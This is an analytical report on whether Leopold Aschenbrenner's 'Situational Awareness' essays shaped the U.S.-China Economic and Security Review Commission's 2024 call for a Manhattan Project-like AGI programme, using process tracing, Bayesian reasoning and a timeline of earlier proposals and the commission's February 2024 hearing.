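# Situational Awareness and the Manhattan Project Framing in US National Security Policy

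## The essays and the commission's recommendation

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is a 165-page series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published online in June 2024. He predicts that AI systems will be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, that systems far more capable than any person will follow within a few years, and that the US government will take charge of building them. He calls this government effort The Project and likens it to the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, issued its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning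 AI that matches or exceeds people across cognitive tasks.

The resemblance raises the question of whether the essays helped bring about the recommendation. But the essays are a personal forecast, written in the first person and often in a tone of alarm, while the recommendation is a paragraph of formal advice that twelve political appointees approved.

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany and graduated from Columbia University in 2021, at nineteen. At OpenAI he worked on "superalignment", the company's name for the problem of controlling AI systems more capable than their makers. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, accusing him of leaking information, a charge he disputes. After publishing the essays, he started an investment fund based on his forecasts.

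### From trend lines to a government project

Each step in the essays' argument depends on the one before. The first is the growth of "effective compute", the amount of calculation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms that make each calculation count for more. Aschenbrenner measures this growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimates that the computing power behind leading models has grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, a little over threefold, and that better algorithms have contributed about the same again. Together, these gains multiply effective compute roughly tenfold each year. He adds another source of progress, "unhobbling", which is harder to quantify. It consists of changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or training it to reason step by step.

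He judges that these trends took OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2, in 2019) to that of a bright high-school student (GPT-4, in 2023). He expects three to six more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with about five as his best guess, and therefore another jump in ability of similar size. That would produce AGI in the sense that matters for the rest of his argument, a system that can do the job of an AI researcher. Extrapolating compute is fairly straightforward, but predicting how much ability it will produce is much less so, because the comparison with schoolchildren is an impression and not a measurement.

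Aschenbrenner argues that once AI can do AI research, laboratories will run enormous numbers of copies of it. In *The Project*, the fourth chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he pictures a hundred million such systems making a decade's advances in a year. This "intelligence explosion" would produce superintelligence, by which he means AI much smarter than humans. He considers several things that might slow the process, including a shortage of computing power for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and concludes that they would probably not prevent it. Much of the essays' urgency depends on this argument, because if automated research sped up progress only modestly, a country that reached AGI a few months late would have time to catch up.

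Aschenbrenner believes it would not. He writes that a lead of months could be decisive in a military conflict, and that the entire existing US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He cites threats such as superhuman hacking, swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a nuclear deterrent before its owner could use it, and new biological weapons. He puts AGI in the same category as nuclear weapons rather than the internet, though he grants that both AGI and nuclear technology have civilian uses.

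A lead is worth little if a rival can copy it. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who obtains the file can run the model. Aschenbrenner thinks security at the leading laboratories is so poor that China could steal the weights and the research ideas behind them. He doubts that any private company could withstand a determined effort by Chinese intelligence, and he concludes that only the US government, with its intelligence agencies and its power to vet and monitor staff, could protect superintelligence. He thinks the need for security is almost enough by itself to make a government project necessary.

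### The chapter "The Project"

Aschenbrenner expects the mood in Washington to change in 2026 or 2027 and expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He predicts that the intelligence explosion will be under way by 2028 or 2029 and that superintelligence will exist by 2030. He expects officials to act in response to events rather than trend lines: AI companies with revenues above $100 billion a year, AI agents that take over ordinary office work, a frightening demonstration such as a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon, or the discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated an American laboratory.

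Aschenbrenner's model for this delayed reaction is the Covid pandemic, when Congress went within weeks from inattention to spending more than a tenth of national income. He also draws on the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939, Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard. The government first responded by forming a committee, which took months to give Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his experiments. British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, but the American committee ignored the report for months, and the full-scale effort began only that December. Aschenbrenner concludes that the government will eventually act, but late and clumsily.

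*Situational Awareness* predicts that the leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge their work under The Project. The quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's, and he compares the merger to the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and the country would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster at record speed. The US would also form a coalition of democracies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, and would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

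Nationalisation is possible in this account but not necessary. Aschenbrenner suggests that the government might work with the laboratories as the Defense Department does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which develop weapons under contract. Cloud providers, AI laboratories and the government might also form a joint venture, which would function as a national security project whatever its legal form. He notes that this would give private firms a far larger role than they have in nuclear weapons, where contractors make components but may never possess a finished bomb. He also wants more oversight than the original Manhattan Project had, including Senate confirmation for the key officials. He leaves the details of these arrangements as "a story for another day".

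Aschenbrenner says twice that his main claim is a prediction about what the government will do, not a case for what it should do, but the chapter also defends The Project at length as the only workable option. He argues that no chief executive should hold military power on this scale, that commercial competition would push companies to neglect safety, and that ordinary regulation is too slow for a crisis that changes every week. He admits that he is not confident in the government's competence, but thinks the alternative is worse. He adds that if a government project is inevitable, an earlier start seems better. A reader in Washington could easily take this as advice. That matters when assessing the essays' influence, because an official who read them and then proposed a programme would be helping to make the forecast come true.

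### The commission and its advice

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner who previously advised Senator Chuck Schumer on national security, said in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview *Are We Ready?* that Congress acted because it trusted neither the Chinese Communist Party nor the executive branch. The commission is part of the legislative branch and monitors both the party and the executive branch.

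The commission's mandate, set out in the U.S. Code under the title *United States-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, is to monitor, investigate and report on the national security implications of US trade and economic ties with China. The Speaker of the House, the House minority leader and the Senate majority and minority leaders each select three of the twelve members, for renewable terms of about two years. According to Kuiken, this gives each party six commissioners. Members must have expertise in national security and US-China relations. They hold security clearances and have one vote each. By 1 December every year, they must send Congress a report with their conclusions and any recommendations. They cannot make policy, and the statute does not require Congress to respond.

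The commission based its 2024 report on six public hearings, including one on emerging technologies, with 59 expert witnesses in total. It also drew on briefings, some of them classified, from government agencies and outside experts. The commissioners then went through the drafts line by line. The *Notice of Open Public Meetings* (2024) in the Federal Register lists editing sessions of one or two days in June, August, September and October, with the last to finish by 11 October. Federal law on advisory committees requires the commission to open to the public the meetings at which it decides on the report's substance and recommendations.

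Staff do most of the research. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, an interview about the following year's report, Leland Miller, another commissioner, said that commissioners drive the agenda and that staff often object when the evidence does not support a claim. Miller and Kuiken both described the commission's job as looking beyond the daily crises that occupy Congress. A proposal that seemed premature to most of Washington would therefore have fit that job.

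All twelve members voted to approve the 2024 report, but it contained 32 recommendations, on subjects from Taiwan to unsafe toys, so the vote does not show how strongly each member felt about any one of them. A better guide to priorities is a separate vote in which the commissioners chose ten recommendations as particularly important, including the AGI programme (Cleveland, 2024, *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*). When Cleveland presented the report to the public, she spoke about Chinese investment in AI but did not mention AGI or a Manhattan Project.

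The AGI item is number one in both the full list of recommendations and the list of ten key recommendations, but the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission did not describe the numbers as a ranking. The full list is numbered by chapter, and the AGI item is the first recommendation in the earliest chapter that has any. The key list does not follow chapter order. It puts the AGI item ahead of a proposal from a later chapter to end the tariff exemption for small parcels, while a biotechnology proposal from the same chapter as the AGI item is fifth, so it is plausible that the commissioners put the AGI programme first on purpose. Kuiken, who says he worked on the proposal with fellow commissioners Cliff Sims and Jacob Helberg, later called it the commission's "number one recommendation".

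Congress is free to ignore the commission's recommendations. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations* that they often lead to no action, though it thought the incoming Trump administration might take up some of the trade measures. Congress does legislate on some of the commission's subjects. In December 2025 the House passed a defence bill that contained the BIOSECURE Act, a measure against Chinese biotechnology companies, and limits on American investment in countries of concern. The Office of Senator John Cornyn (2025) announced later that month that President Trump had signed the investment measures into law. The commission had made recommendations on both subjects in 2024, though not in the same terms. On investment, for example, it wanted a new office in the executive branch.

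Kuiken says that the idea for the BIOSECURE Act came from the commission. The House Select Committee on China presented the act and the investment limits as its own achievements in *Select Committee Victories Pass the House In the NDAA* (2025). Both have an interest in who gets the credit, and both may be partly right, since many people can shape a proposal before it becomes law. It is hard to trace the commission's recommendation to the essays for the same reason.

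### What the commission recommended

The full text of the recommendation takes up less than a page in the commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The commission asks Congress to "establish and fund" a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. It defines AGI as systems that equal or exceed human capabilities in all cognitive domains, and adds that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are different standards. A system could match a competent person at everything and still fall well short of the best mathematician or surgeon, whereas one that beat the best people at every task would be close to what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence. Congress could therefore not easily have said when the programme had reached its goal.

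One of the recommendation's two specific measures would give the executive branch broad authority to sign funded multiyear contracts with "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". Congress normally provides money a year at a time, so an agency can't easily promise a company steady purchases over a longer period. A company deciding whether to build a data centre or a power plant would want that promise, because it recovers the cost over many years. The commission evidently intended private firms to carry out the programme under contract.

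The commission's other measure would have the secretary of defense give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The rating belongs to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of federal rules based on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Suppliers must fill government orders with a DO rating before ordinary commercial orders, and orders with a DX rating before all others. The obligation passes down the supply chain, so a contractor with a DX order also gets priority for the parts it needs. The Defense Department reserves DX ratings for a few programmes. In 2007, for instance, it gave one to the mine-resistant vehicles that American troops needed in Iraq.

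A DX rating could help an AGI programme considerably, because advanced chips and electrical equipment have been in short supply and DX orders would take precedence over those of commercial customers. But a rating does not create or fund a programme, and the commission did not specify which items would qualify. It also did not name a lead agency, a budget or a deadline for the programme as a whole.

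The recommendation's ambition lies mostly in its comparison to the Manhattan Project, the American effort, with British and Canadian participation, to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The US Army Corps of Engineers set it up in the summer of 1942 as the Manhattan Engineer District. General Leslie Groves ran it from that September until a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over at the end of 1946. Groves had authority over research, construction, procurement and security, and could claim the highest wartime priority for scarce materials, much as a DX rating allows. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the weapons. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, and plants at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. Companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide built and operated much of these two sites under contract.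 At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. It cost about $2 billion, or somewhat over $30 billion in today's money. Roughly four-fifths of that went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, and about 4 per cent to Los Alamos. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to provide trillions for The Project, which would make it dozens of times more expensive than the Manhattan Project.

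### Three questions about influence

People who say that the essays influenced US policy may mean at least three things. The first is that the essays caused the recommendation, so that if Aschenbrenner had never published them, the commission would not have asked for an AGI programme in 2024. This would be false if the commissioners had settled on the idea before June 2024, or if they would have reached it anyway from hearings, briefings and conversations with people in the industry.

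People who say the essays influenced the commission may instead mean that the essays shaped the form of its recommendation. The commissioners could have been ready to propose a large federal AI effort for their own reasons, and taken from Aschenbrenner the comparison with the Manhattan Project or the decision to aim at AGI rather than AI in general. This kind of influence is easier to believe, since people can borrow a phrase without changing their minds. However, Aschenbrenner did not invent the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb, and he and the commissioners may both have drawn on ideas already in circulation.

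Finally, they may mean that the essays changed how people in American national security think about advanced AI. This could be true even if no commissioner had read them. But the essays may not have had this wider effect even if they were the commission's main inspiration, because the commission has twelve members and no power to act, and the officials who do have that power may have paid no attention to the essays or the commission's recommendation.

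## How to test whether a forecast influenced a decision

The claim that Aschenbrenner's essays influenced the commission's recommendation is counterfactual. It implies that if he had never published them, the commission would not have made the same recommendation in the same form at the same time. The commissioners might, for example, have compared their programme to the Apollo moon landings instead of the Manhattan Project, or waited until their 2025 report. Nobody can test this directly, because nobody can rerun 2024 without the essays.

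The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, describes counterfactual analysis as trying to predict how history would have gone if a few elements had been different. He adds that every such prediction rests on a theory. For example, someone who thinks officials take their ideas from what they read will imagine 2024 without the essays differently from someone who thinks officials repeat what their colleagues are already discussing.

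Suppose a commissioner got the idea from the essays in July but would otherwise have heard it from a technology executive in September. The commission would have made the same recommendation without the essays, even though the idea came from them. A researcher therefore has to ask both how the idea reached the commission and what would have happened without the essays. Evidence of how the idea reached the commission is usually easier to find.

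### Five explanations for the resemblance

One explanation is that a commissioner or staff member read the essays between June and October 2024 and put something from them into the draft. In that case, the draft should have changed after June, and it might contain details specific to the essays, such as the dates they give or their name for the government effort.

Influence could also have been indirect. A commissioner who truthfully says he never read Aschenbrenner might still have heard about the essays on a podcast, in a news article or from a friend who had read them. Ideas lose detail as people pass them on, so the recommendation would probably share the essays' general outline but little of their argument or vocabulary.

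The essays and the recommendation may also have both drawn on ideas already in circulation. *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories*, a chapter of Van Evera's textbook on research methods, gives the example of monthly mitten and snow blower sales in the northern United States. They rise and fall together because winter causes both, though neither causes the other. To test for a common source, a researcher would look for the same proposal in earlier texts and for people whom both Aschenbrenner and the commissioners knew.

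Commissioners who believed the country was racing for a powerful technology could have thought of the Manhattan Project on their own, from general knowledge, because it is one of the few crash programmes that most Americans can name. If so, the two texts should agree on the obvious parts of the comparison and differ on much of the rest.

Finally, the commissioners might have settled on the programme for their own reasons and used the essays afterwards to support it. The sociologist Carol Weiss called such strategic or symbolic uses of research tactical. She distinguished them from instrumental uses, in which officials apply findings directly to a decision, and conceptual uses, which change how officials think about a problem (National Research Council, *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy*, 2012). Commissioners who used the essays tactically could cite and praise them even if the essays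 had no effect on the decision.

Several of these explanations could be partly true. For example, a commissioner who already favoured a federal programme might have become more confident after reading the essays. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, recommend recasting overlapping explanations as mutually exclusive ones that specify how much each cause contributed. For the commission, the options might be that the idea came mainly from the essays, mainly from a common source, or from both about equally. The boundaries between these options are vague, a problem Fairfield and Charman acknowledge in their own example of presidents with mixed motives.

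### Process tracing and its four tests

Political scientists choose among such explanations by process tracing, a method for drawing causal conclusions about a single case. The researcher works out what traces each rival explanation should have left and then looks for them. According to Van Evera, the value of a trace depends on how certain and how unique the prediction of it is. A prediction is certain if the explanation could hardly be true without the trace, and unique if no other plausible explanation would produce it. He combines these two properties to define four tests, which later writers on the method, including Andrew Bennett and David Collier, adopted.

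A hoop test checks a prediction that must hold if a hypothesis is true but could also hold if it is false. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in town on the day of the murder. If he was not, he is innocent, but his presence does not prove him guilty. For the essays, the most important hoop test is that the commissioners must not have settled on the recommendation before June 2024. If they agreed on it later, the essays may have influenced them, but they may also have drawn on a source the essays shared or come up with the idea independently. Someone involved in the drafting must also have read the essays or picked up their ideas from other people.

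A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be unlikely if the hypothesis were false, but that could be missing even if it were true. A suspect found holding a smoking gun moments after a shooting is very probably guilty, but not having one doesn't prove innocence. For the essays, such evidence would be an email in which a commissioner sent them to the staff and asked for a recommendation along the same lines. An early draft that repeated an unusual mistake from the essays would be nearly as good. Failing to find either would mean little, because people seldom record that they got an idea from something they read.

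Doubly decisive tests check predictions that are both certain and unique. Van Evera gives the example of a bank's security camera, whose film can convict a robber or clear an innocent suspect. A complete, dated set of the commission's drafts and internal messages might similarly show whether the essays influenced its decision. Researchers rarely obtain such a record of a recent decision, and it would still omit what the commissioners said in person.

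Most evidence is neither certain nor unique. Van Evera calls such evidence a "straw in the wind". The five-month gap between the essays and the recommendation would be an example, as would a friendship between Aschenbrenner and a commissioner. Both are somewhat more likely if the essays influenced the recommendation, but easy to explain if they didn't.

Deciding which test applies takes background knowledge. A comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project would be close to a smoking gun if nobody had made it before June 2024, and a straw in the wind if hundreds of people had. Historians of the First World War have had a similar dispute about a bellicose meeting Kaiser Wilhelm II held with his military leaders in December 1912. Some treat it as a smoking gun for a German plot to start a major war. As Van Evera recounts, their critics reply that the Kaiser often blew off steam by saying things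 he did not mean. Both sides accept that the meeting took place but disagree about how likely it was without a plot.

### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Fairfield and Charman consider the four named tests unnecessary, because evidence differs in strength and not in kind. They prefer to apply Bayes' rule directly. For two rival explanations, H₁ and H₂, and a piece of evidence E, the rule is:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

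The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the odds between the explanations after the researcher considers the evidence. The first bracket is the odds beforehand, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Fairfield and Charman advise researchers to estimate this ratio by imagining a world where one explanation is true, then a world where the other is true, and asking how surprising the evidence would be in each.

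The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst starts with a 20% probability that the essays influenced the recommendation, or odds of 1 to 4. She then finds a rare phrase in both texts. She would expect such a match 60% of the time with influence and 5% of the time without it, so the likelihood ratio is 12. Multiplying 1/4 by 12 gives odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. If the phrase were common enough that she would expect a match 50% of the time without influence, the ratio would be 1.2, and the probability would rise to only about 23%.

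| What she finds | Chance with influence | Chance without influence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of influence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare phrase in both texts | 60% | 5% | 12 | 75% |
| Rare phrase missing from the recommendation | 40% | 95% | 0.42 | about 10% |
| Common phrase in both texts | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | about 23% |
| Common phrase missing from the recommendation | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | about 17% |

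Each phrase has a 60% chance of appearing if there was influence. They differ only in the chance of a match without influence, which people easily overlook when they notice a resemblance. If that chance were 20% instead of 5% for the rare phrase, the probability of influence would rise to 43% instead of 75%. The result also depends on the starting probability. With the original likelihood ratio of 12, a sceptic who began at 5% would end at 39%, and someone who began at 50% would end at 92%. Fairfield and Charman suggest that researchers can report the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own starting probabilities.

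They also object to grouping all the rival explanations together as "no influence". They give the example of a murder suspect's glove found at the scene of the crime. The glove is strong evidence against him if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if it is his bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. The same applies to a shared phrase. Suppose it would appear 60% of the time under influence, 30% under a common source and 1% under independent invention. The match would then favour influence over independent invention by sixty to one, but over a common source by only two to one, so similar wording does much less to rule out a common source.

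Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They suggest about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, for decisive evidence. They criticise Bennett's illustration of a smoking-gun test, in which the ratio is only 4, or 6 decibels. The rare phrase in the example above comes to about 11 decibels, and the common phrase to less than one. One decibel is about the smallest change in belief that a person can reliably judge.

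A researcher can add the decibels from separate pieces of evidence, but has to judge each piece in light of those already counted. If two journalists reported that the essays had inspired the commission, the second might have taken the claim from the first. Counting a likelihood ratio of 12 twice would raise the probability from 20% to 97%, even though both reports could rest on one person's guess.

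For testimony, Fairfield and Charman treat the fact that a particular person made a statement as the evidence, and ask how likely that person would have been to make it under each explanation. A commissioner who had never read the essays would deny being influenced by them, but so might one who had taken the idea from them and wanted credit for it. A denial would therefore be weaker evidence against influence than it sounds.

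Fairfield and Charman themselves warn that numbers of this kind are partly arbitrary. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Charman, Fairfield and Bennett, 2021) defended the method after other scholars questioned how to apply it and whether its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Even rough numbers can help show where people disagree. Two people who agree that a phrase appears in both texts but disagree about influence may find that they differ over how common the phrase was in early 2024, which they can look up.

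### How ideas reach policy

A researcher also needs some idea of how proposals normally reach officials, to know what traces to expect. The political scientist John Kingdon gave one account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews about federal health and transport policy. He described three streams that develop largely separately: the problems that officials worry about, the proposals that specialists work on, and political events such as elections. A proposal has its best chance when the streams come together in a "policy window", which may be brief. People he called "policy entrepreneurs" keep a favoured proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem is getting attention.

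Some windows open unpredictably, such as after a disaster, and others open on a schedule. The commission's annual report is a small scheduled window, since its members decide every autumn what to recommend. If the AGI programme came about as Kingdon describes, it should be possible to find out who promoted it and roughly when. The original source of the idea may be much harder to find. Kingdon thought the search for origins never ends, because every idea has predecessors, and that it is more useful to ask why people were ready to take up an idea when they did. Even on this account, the essays could have mattered by making commissioners more receptive to a proposal that somebody else had brought them.

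Weiss described a slower process, which she called "enlightenment". According to AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 article *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, she argued that particular findings seldom lead to particular policies, and that most social research affects policy through general concepts "percolating through informed publics". Carrie Conaway, recommending an earlier article by Weiss to educators, highlights her observation that officials use research more to orient themselves to a problem than to find a solution. Weiss noted that the idea of enlightenment is comforting because it suggests that the truth will win without any special effort, but that unsound ideas can spread in the same way.

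Enlightenment leaves few traces because it happens gradually. An official meets an idea in several conversations and articles over months or years, forgets where it came from and comes to regard it as common sense, so she would not think to cite it. A lack of traces therefore hardly counts as evidence against enlightenment, though it isn't evidence for it either.

The five months between the essays and the recommendation are also short for a process of this kind. Weiss's account is more relevant to the broader claim that the essays changed how American security officials think about AI. To test that claim, a researcher would have to compare what many officials said before and after June 2024, and account for everything else that could have changed their minds, including progress in AI.

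### Why a missing citation is weak evidence

A missing citation to Aschenbrenner counts against his influence on the commission only to the extent that influence would have led the commission to cite him. Van Evera discusses a similar problem in the debate over the Spanish-American War of 1898, which some historians attribute to a conspiracy of American leaders who wanted to seize the Philippines. Other historians reply that the leaders' diaries, letters and official papers never mention a conspiracy, and the first group answers that good conspirators leave no records. Van Evera points out that the dispute depends on how confidently one should expect a conspiracy to leave a visible record. The same reasoning applies to citations, even when nobody is hiding anything.

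A committee that advises Congress has much less reason to credit its sources than scholars, who have a professional duty to do so. The commissioner who read the essays may not have written the sentence. Staff who need to support a claim may prefer to cite testimony from a hearing or a government report over a young investor's self-published forecast. Twelve commissioners from two parties also have to agree on the text, and naming a controversial author would give some of them a reason to object. If the influence was indirect, the drafters may not have known there was anything to cite.

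Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a committee would cite the essays 10% of the time if it had taken an idea from them and 2% of the time if it had not. A missing citation would then lower the probability of influence from 20% to just under 19%. For a scholar who would cite an influential source 90% of the time, a missing citation would lower it to about 2.5%.

With the committee's numbers, finding a citation would raise the probability of influence from 20% to about 56%. The researcher would still need to know when staff added the citation, because they might have done so after the recommendation was finished, to support a view the commissioners already held.

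## Timing: what came before and after June 2024

Aschenbrenner published the essays on 4 June 2024, and the commission released its report 24 weeks later, on 19 November. The essays had less time than that to affect the recommendation, because the commissioners planned to finish editing in October. How much the essays could have added also depends on what people were already saying about AI before June.

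| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues its final report |
| May 2023 | Samuel Hammond calls for a Manhattan Project for AI safety |
| July 2023 | The film *Oppenheimer* opens, and Alex Karp publishes an article on AI weapons called "Our Oppenheimer Moment" |
| 1 February 2024 | The commission holds a hearing on emerging technologies |
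| 4 June 2024 | Aschenbrenner publishes the essays |
| 15 June 2024 | John Naughton writes about them in the *Observer* |
| 20–21 June 2024 | First planned session to edit the commission's report |
| Mid-July 2024 | The press reports that Trump allies are drafting an order for military "Manhattan Projects" |
| 1–2 August 2024 | Second planned editing session |
| 12–13 September 2024 | Third planned editing session |
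| 10–11 October 2024 | Last planned editing session |
| 19 November 2024 | The commission releases its report |

### Earlier calls for a national AI effort

Advisers to the US government were asking for a large federal effort on AI more than three years before Situational Awareness was published. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary body set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Its final report, in March 2021, urged the government to double its spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. In their opening letter, Schmidt and his vice chair, Robert Work, wrote that the race for AI was unlike the race to the moon. They defended the cost by pointing to the interstate highways that President Eisenhower and Congress had funded in the 1950s. The commission evidently made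 its case for heavy spending to stay ahead in AI without modelling the effort on the atomic bomb.

Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, did use the bomb as his model in a May 2023 Politico article, "We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety". He wanted the government to bring the leading AI companies together, have them disclose their plans in confidence, and build highly secure data centres. Aschenbrenner later described a similar arrangement, The Project, in which researchers from rival laboratories work together under government protection. But unlike the commission, which wanted the country to race, Hammond hoped to stop the companies from racing one another.

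Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the US military, opposed slowing down. In "Our Oppenheimer Moment", a *New York Times* article of July 2023, he argued that fear of AI weapons should not stop the US from building them. The article came out within days of Christopher Nolan's film about Robert Oppenheimer. While promoting the film, Nolan said that leading AI researchers were calling the present their own Oppenheimer moment. *Oppenheimer* won the Academy Award for best picture in March 2024, so the Manhattan Project was unusually familiar to Americans when Aschenbrenner was finishing the essays and the commission was preparing its report. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, also advised Karp.

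These precedents make it easier to believe that the commissioners thought of the comparison without Aschenbrenner. But Schmidt and Work wanted faster progress in AI generally, Hammond wanted to make advanced AI safe, and Karp wanted better weapons. None of them proposed a Manhattan Project to build AGI before China. An earlier text proposing that would be much stronger evidence for a common source than another article that mentioned Oppenheimer.

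### The commission's hearing of February 2024

On 1 February 2024, four months before the *Situational Awareness* essays, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission held the first hearing for its 2024 report. The hearing transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), records three panels, which covered Chinese equipment and software in American networks, China's military use of AI and quantum technology, and its progress in commercial AI, biotechnology and batteries.

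Helberg, who later worked on the AGI proposal, chaired the hearing with another commissioner, Michael Wessel. In his opening statement he called AI "a factory for intelligence", a system that could solve any puzzle, from finding a flaw in software to predicting how an adversary would respond. He thought the greatest risk to the country was underestimating how much intelligence would change military power over the next decade. China has four times the population of the US, so he said that if it merely caught up in technology and productivity, it could have four times the economy and perhaps four times the military. He therefore believed that parity would mean the West was losing, and he wanted "technology dominance" to guide American policy.

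Aschenbrenner also treats AI as a general ability to solve problems and argues that the US needs a clear lead. Helberg's reasons differed somewhat. He based his case on China's population, whereas the essays rely on how fast automated research would widen a lead. His opening statement also did not predict when AI would match or surpass people. But he already held much of the outlook behind the recommendation while Aschenbrenner was still at OpenAI. When Helberg defended the recommendation in November, he argued similarly that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power.

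The expert witnesses were more cautious. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said there was little public evidence that the Chinese military had deployed AI systems at scale, and that its drones still relied heavily on human operators. In his written testimony, he expected most near- and medium-term changes from AI to be incremental and narrow, though some later ones could be revolutionary. He thought corruption, a shortage of trained people and the Communist Party's insistence on control might hold China back.

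Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, a researcher at RAND, spoke mainly about China's use of language models to manipulate opinion on social media. He also worried that Xi Jinping, who has publicly disparaged his own senior officers, might one day trust an AI system too much because he had so little confidence in them. Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the Chinese state spends heavily on AI but wastes much of the money. Its "guidance funds", which combine public and private investment, suffered from corruption and poor coordination, and the amount they raised fell by 35 per cent in 2022. She added that American restrictions on chips might make it harder for China to train large language models.

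Stokes and Luong both advised Congress, but neither proposed a crash programme. Stokes wanted the US to build better military AI and test it thoroughly, limit China's progress, shape international rules, and talk to Beijing about the risks. He also wanted more intelligence on Chinese military AI. When the commission's vice chair, Reva Price, asked what Congress might do about this, he suggested a new section in the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military. Luong recommended better assessments of Chinese technology, carefully drawn limits on American investment, and sharing information with allies.

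Parts of the hearing did touch on matters that the recommendation later raised. Stokes complained that the Pentagon's purchasing system dated from the twentieth century and was poorly suited to new technology, a problem that multiyear contracts might ease. Nazak Nikakhtar, a trade lawyer, mentioned the Defense Production Act, the law behind DX ratings, but she was interested in a different power under the act, which she thought the government could use to make TikTok answer questions about how it handled data.

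People at the hearing who compared AI to an earlier technology chose electricity. Stokes put AI in the same class as electricity and railroads, technologies so general that nobody can foresee all their uses. Aaron Friedberg, a commissioner, made the same comparison when he asked whether export controls could single out the military uses of AI. Countries benefit from a general technology by spreading it through their economies over many years, while the Manhattan Project was a secret effort to produce one kind of weapon. By November, the commissioners had approved a recommendation based on the Manhattan Project model.

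The opening statements by Helberg and Wessel don't use the term AGI or mention the Manhattan Project. Neither do the questions and answers on military AI, where a commissioner who wanted an American programme would have had a good opportunity to raise it. The title of that panel, "China's Race to Transform its Military Through AI and Quantum", uses "race" to describe China's effort to modernise its forces. These omissions are only modest evidence that the commission had not yet settled on the AGI programme, because the hearing was about Chinese technology and a commissioner might have saved an idea for an American programme for the discussion of recommendations.

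The commission's membership also changed between the hearing and the report. The transcript lists seven commissioners, and the report lists 12, adding Carte Goodwin, Michael Kuiken, Leland Miller, Cliff Sims and Jonathan Stivers. By Kuiken's account, he and Sims were two of the three commissioners who worked on the AGI proposal. If either brought the idea with him, that alone could explain why the November recommendation was so different from the February discussion. Their arrival is a serious alternative explanation to the essays, unless they got the idea from the essays.

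### When the commission wrote its report

An official at the commission signed the notice of its editing sessions on 31 May, four days before Aschenbrenner published the essays, so the essays did not affect the schedule. The notice appeared in the Federal Register on 5 June.

The notice also listed the subjects the commissioners would discuss, including China's progress in emerging technologies. The list included neither AGI nor an American AI programme, though the commissioners could take up any other matter within their mandate. It followed the chapters of the report and did not describe possible recommendations, so the commissioners could already have been considering an AGI programme that the notice didn't mention.

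The first session came 16 days after the essays, but this was a coincidence. According to an earlier Federal Register notice, the commission had planned to begin editing its previous report at almost the same point in the year, on 22 June 2023. An idea that reached the commissioners in early June 2024 would have arrived at a convenient time, just before they began reviewing the drafts together.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission probably kept to its schedule. Justia's *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission 2024* (2024), an online list of the commission's official notices, shows no revised dates between the June schedule and the announcement of the November release. In its letter to Congress, the commission also described the report as current as of 11 October, the last day it had set aside for editing. Small changes could still have gone unrecorded, since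 the commission told the public in the notice to contact it for updates.

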